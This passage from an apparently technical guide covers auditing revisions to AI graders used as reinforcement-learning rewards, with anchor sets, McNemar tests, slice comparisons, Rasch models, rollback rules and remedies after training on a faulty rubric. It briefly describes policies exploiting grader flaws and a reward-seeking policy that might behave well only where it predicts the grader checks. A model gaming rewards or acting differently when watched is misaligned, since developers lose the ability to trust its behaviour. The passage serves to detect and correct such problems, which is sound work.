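where σ is the standard deviation of the change in score from one item to another. If σ is 50 points on a thousand-point scale, detecting a shift of 20 points takes about 49 anchors, and detecting a shift of 10 takes about 196. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preprint on AI graders marking school essays, reports similar numbers. Regrading 20 essays had at least an 86% chance of revealing four of the five version changes in the study. The smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100 essays for near-certain detection.

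Testing with yes-or-no verdicts takes a much larger sample. If an edit flips 10% of verdicts and the net change in the pass rate is 2 percentage points, σ is about 0.32 and the formula requires nearly 2,000 verdicts. An anchor set of 200 can therefore reveal a serious fault but is not large enough to confirm an improvement that small.

A useful set includes borderline responses and known exploits as well as clearly good and bad responses. It should also include edited pairs. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) explains that a valid grader keeps its verdict when an edit preserves the quality being judged, and changes its verdict when a small edit alters that quality. In the paper's comparison, graders that scored high on stability under harmless edits (0.945) scored only 0.319 on sensitivity to edits that mattered. A pair for the chest-pain rubric might be two nearly identical responses,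 with the advice to call for help missing from one.

If the developer deliberately changes the standard, some of the trusted grades have to change too. Experts should regrade the affected anchors under the new standard before anyone sees the grader's verdicts. The anchors that the edit shouldn't affect act as a control.

### Regrading stored responses

Anchors are hand-picked, so they can misstate how much a grader has changed. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on a larger pool. The anchors understated the change when GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, with a shift of 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. These differences may come partly from the units, because Zhang and Yang divided each shift by the spread of scores in its own sample.

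The developer should therefore also regrade a large sample of the policy's recent responses. Keeping whole groups of responses to the same prompt lets the developer recalculate the advantages. The old version should grade the sample twice, because some verdicts change even when nothing else does. After the move from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, 37% of the top-ranked 30% of proposals were different, only 12 percentage points more than when a single version graded the pool twice.

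Zhang and Yang describe a grader's score for response x as

$$s(x) = g\big(w^\top z(x) + b\big)$$

Here z lists the grader's assessments of separate qualities, w weights them, b sets the overall strictness, and g converts the total into a score. Changing b alters only the strictness, while changing w can alter the ranking of responses. If g flattens, as it did with Mistral Small 3.2, different responses get the same score and training gets little signal.

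The Mistral grader still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so a developer who read only the explanations would have thought it was working. It also still distinguished good from bad in a test on code. Zhang and Yang suggest that an audit of about 200 grading calls can distinguish the kinds of change, although they chose their thresholds after seeing some of the data.

### Reading the flipped verdicts

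Suppose a developer regrades 1,000 stored responses under a revised rubric, and 65 that used to fail now pass while 55 that used to pass now fail. The revision has changed 120 verdicts, but the number of passes has risen only from 600 to 610, so comparing just the totals could make the revision look harmless.

A paired test, in this case McNemar's test, ignores the 880 responses whose verdicts stayed the same. If the edit has no overall effect on strictness, each flip is equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

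$$z = \frac{65 - 55}{\sqrt{65 + 55}} \approx 0.91$$

A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 36% of the time. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 percentage points, half what it would be if the developer treated the two pass rates as coming from separate samples.

The result still doesn't show whether the flips are correct. To find out, someone has to read them, preferably without knowing which version gave which verdict. If the developer has trusted verdicts to compare against, they can apply the same test to the numbers of corrections and new errors.

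The test can mislead when several verdicts come from the same response. Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry experiment had 54 corrected and 32 spoiled verdicts, for which the formula gives a z of 2.4. That would normally count as significant, but they declined to run the test because each student's answer supplied several verdicts, and one misreading can flip several of them together. If this raised the variance by 50%, z would fall to 1.9, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. A developer can avoid the problem by adding up the net change for each prompt and treating prompts, rather than verdicts, as the independent units.

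### Comparing slices

A slice is a subset of responses that share a feature. For example, if 200 of the 1,000 responses contain a disclaimer, such as a reminder to see a doctor, those 200 form a slice.

| Responses | Pass, old rubric | Pass, new rubric | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With disclaimer (200) | 100 (50.0%) | 140 (70.0%) | 45 | 5 |
| Without disclaimer (800) | 500 (62.5%) | 470 (58.75%) | 20 | 50 |
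| All (1,000) | 600 (60.0%) | 610 (61.0%) | 65 | 55 |

Responses with disclaimers pass 12.5 percentage points less often than the others under the old rubric and 11.25 points more often under the new one. The paired test of the change in pass rate between rubrics gives z = 5.7 for responses with disclaimers and −3.6 for the rest, so chance is a poor explanation for either change.

Before concluding that training would now favour disclaimers, the developer should compare responses to the same prompt. Most of the disclaimers might come from prompts about drug doses, where every response contains one. If the new rubric is more lenient on all answers about doses, the table could look exactly as it does here. But the advantages within each prompt's group of responses wouldn't change, so training wouldn't reward disclaimers any more than before.

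For each prompt p that has responses of both kinds, let a be the pass rate with a disclaimer and b the pass rate without one. The change that matters for training is

$$D_p = (a_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{new}}) - (a_{\text{old}} - b_{\text{old}})$$

If one prompt's two figures change from 50% and 75% to 75% and 50%, D for that prompt is 50 percentage points. The developer averages D over the prompts and calculates the standard error from how much D varies between them. OpenAI also compared responses to the same task when it searched for the source of the goblins. Responses with disclaimers may differ from those without in other ways, so a stricter check is to add a disclaimer to a response, or delete one, and regrade it.

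Averages can hide shifts like these in practice. The average changed little between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, but the newer version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. That may be an improvement, since the newer version also separated flawed proposals from sound ones much better, but a developer would want to know about it. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in quality confined to one topic, but a monitor that tracked each topic separately could.

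Obvious slices to check include length, confident tone, refusals, subject and any habit the policy has shown before. If the developer checks 20 slices at the 5% level, on average one will look significant by chance, so the developer should confirm any surprising result on new responses.

### What exam boards do

Exam boards have a similar problem. Different examiners may give the same essay different marks, and an examiner's standard can shift during weeks of marking. Boards therefore have examiners mark anchor papers, which are scripts whose grades have already been agreed, and repeat this to detect drift. To compare scores from different versions of a test, they link the versions through questions or scripts that both contain.

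Sunkavalli applied methods from this field to 12 AI graders and 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, every grader's scores correlated similarly with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the graders' average marks differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that changed versions between two cohorts could have mistaken the change for a decline in its pupils' writing.

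Linking the two versions through 100 essays with human marks removed this false decline on average, though most single uses were still off by up to about 13 points. But correcting each grader's average left much of the error on individual essays, where the typical error fell only from 191 points to 160. Sunkavalli describes these tests of remedies as exploratory.

A common statistical tool for this work is many-facet Rasch measurement, which estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the marker together. In the version used by *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), the odds that a marker gives the next score up instead of the current one are

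$$\log\frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

where θ is the quality of item i, ρ the severity of rater r, δ the difficulty of scoring well on quality d, and τ the difficulty of moving up from score c. If a new grader has a severity 0.7 higher than the old one, its odds of giving the higher score are half as large. Once both versions have marked the same anchors, the model can put their scores on a common scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted models of this type to nine language models' ratings of hate speech and recommend them for checking AI graders as well.

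The basic model gives each rater one level of severity, so it can't represent a grader that is lenient only towards disclaimers. A developer would have to add a term for the combination of grader and feature, and that term matters more for reinforcement learning than overall severity does.

The comparison with exams also fails in a more serious way, because training adjusts a policy through thousands of updates to raise its scores from the grader. Pupils do learn what examiners like, but much less directly. An exam board also divides scripts among many examiners whose biases partly cancel, while one AI grader may supply every reward in a run. The policy moves towards whatever that grader wrongly rewards, so an anchor set from last month may contain none of the new exploits. The developer should keep the old anchors for comparison but add new responses from the policy at every revision.

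### New data and a short training run

Ding and colleagues showed that a rubric edit can pass its benchmark check and still make the grader worse elsewhere. The final test should therefore use prompts that nobody looked at while editing, including kinds of prompt that the benchmark doesn't cover. If the developer edits the rubric again after seeing the results, that test set becomes part of the editing data.

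MetaRubric (Fan and Yoon) accepts a rewritten criterion only if the grader's agreement with the reference panel rises by more than 0.02 on 20 held-out cases. The model proposing the edit has no access to the held-out responses or the panel's verdicts.

Twenty cases are too few to make such a small threshold reliable. If each case has one verdict, a single flip changes agreement by 0.05. A rewording that flips one verdict at random would then have an even chance of meeting the threshold, though it would still have to pass the separate review of its meaning. The grader, panel and reviewer are also all GPT-5.4-mini, so the test can miss an error that the model makes in every role.

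Regrading can't show how the policy will respond to a new reward. An easy way to get a first indication is to compare the responses that score highest in each stored group under the old and new versions of the rubric. If disclaimers appear in 20% of all responses but in 35% of those the new version scores highest, training on it will probably make disclaimers more common. This check only covers behaviour the policy already produces.

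The more direct test is to train two copies of the policy from the same checkpoint, one with each version of the rubric, and keep everything else the same. Sodhi and colleagues call for such tests, partly because an edit might introduce new faults. A judge that took no part in the revision should compare the two policies. The developer should also measure the revision's predicted effect directly, and check answers to prompts where the revised rubric doesn't apply, in case a habit learned under the rubric has spread to them.

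Each version of the rubric needs at least two runs. When Yang and colleagues repeated one of their Rubric Dropout runs, the score changed by 3 points, enough to hide the effect of most rubric edits. A short comparison will also miss late problems, such as the planted self-praise habit that took hundreds of steps to appear. Starting a second comparison from a late checkpoint might expose problems that appear only after the policy has learned to meet the easier criteria.

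### Rollback conditions and version records

Before the full run starts, the developer should write down which results would make them return to the old version, since a bad result is easy to explain away later. For the disclaimer example, they might roll back if more than 30% of ordinary answers contain a disclaimer, or if agreement on the safety anchors falls by more than two verdicts. They might also roll back if an independent judge prefers the policy trained with the old version by a wider margin than it shows between two policies trained with the same version.

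Checking such conditions repeatedly creates false alarms. Li simulated a common method that runs an ordinary significance test on the most recent anchor grades every time a new grade arrives. It raised an alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on the other, although nothing had changed.

Li's alternative resembles a series of bets that the grader has changed. Each bet starts with a stake of 1, which grows when the gap between the grader's score and the human grade moves in the predicted direction and shrinks otherwise. If the grader hasn't changed, the expected stake never rises above 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often anyone checks. Li ran ten such bets on one dataset, one for each direction of change in five qualities, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 10%. The measured rate was 3%.

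A developer can roll back only if they have kept the old rubric, access to the old grader, and a checkpoint that includes the optimiser's state as well as the model. Fan and Yoon's published configuration saves all of the training state every ten updates. The developer may not control access to the grader. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4 had marked the Portuguese essays, but the provider stopped serving it before it had marked the English ones.

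A version record should contain the grader's verdicts as well as the name of the grader model. It should link each grade to the exact rubric text, grader version, prompt, sampling settings and scoring formula, and to the policy checkpoint that wrote the response. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts some less obvious details as part of a grader's reliability, including whether the software could read the grader's output and what it did when it couldn't. If the software records unreadable output as "not met", the grader can appear stricter than it is.

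### When a model has already trained on a faulty version

The developer can continue training with a corrected rubric, filter the data, or retrain from an earlier checkpoint. None of the studies cited here compares these options, so the advice below is based mostly on reasoning.

Continuing is the cheapest option and keeps whatever else the policy has learned. But GRPO can discourage a habit only in groups where some responses have it and others don't. If the habit occurs in a share p of responses, independently of one another, the chance that a group of eight contains both kinds is

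$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This figure is 99% when half of responses have the habit, 57% when nine in ten do, and only 8% when 99 in 100 do. If the correction is made early, there are therefore many more responses without the habit to reward. If the habit has become nearly universal, the developer could first train the policy on some good responses without it and then resume reinforcement learning.

Continuing training is also riskier when the fault concerns honesty or safety, because a reward-seeking policy might improve its behavior only where it predicts the corrected grader will check.

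Filtering applies when the developer used faulty grades to select or label training examples. Suppose the developer had selected 610 responses with the faulty new rubric in the disclaimer example. Regrading those with the old rubric would remove the 65 that fail it, but the developer could recover the 55 good responses that the new rubric had excluded only if they were still in storage. Filtering also doesn't change a model that has already trained on the bad examples, though the developer can use the filtered data to train the next model or to retrain the same one from an earlier checkpoint.

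Retraining is the most reliable way to remove the fault, provided the developer starts from the last checkpoint before the faulty rubric version affected any training data. The developer can find that checkpoint using the version record, and it may be much earlier than the point where somebody noticed a problem. If the starting model had learned from a faulty model's outputs, as may have happened with OpenAI's goblins, even the first checkpoint of the run already has the fault.

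Retraining may also lose gains that depended on the order of earlier revisions. Retraining with only MetaRubric's final rubric did poorly on HealthBench-Hard and on a test about dental X-rays, where it recovered just 20.7% of the full method's gain. That retraining also left out further adaptation of the rubric, which may explain part of the shortfall. Still, a developer whose rubric changed several times should probably replay the sequence with the faulty version corrected, instead of applying the latest rubric from the start.

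Continuing training with the corrected rubric is usually sensible if the model has picked up a harmless verbal habit that appears in a minority of responses. Retraining is easier to justify if the habit is false reassurance about chest pain. For cases in between, the developer can try a short continuation first, and retrain if the habit doesn't decline on prompts that the corrected rubric doesn't grade.
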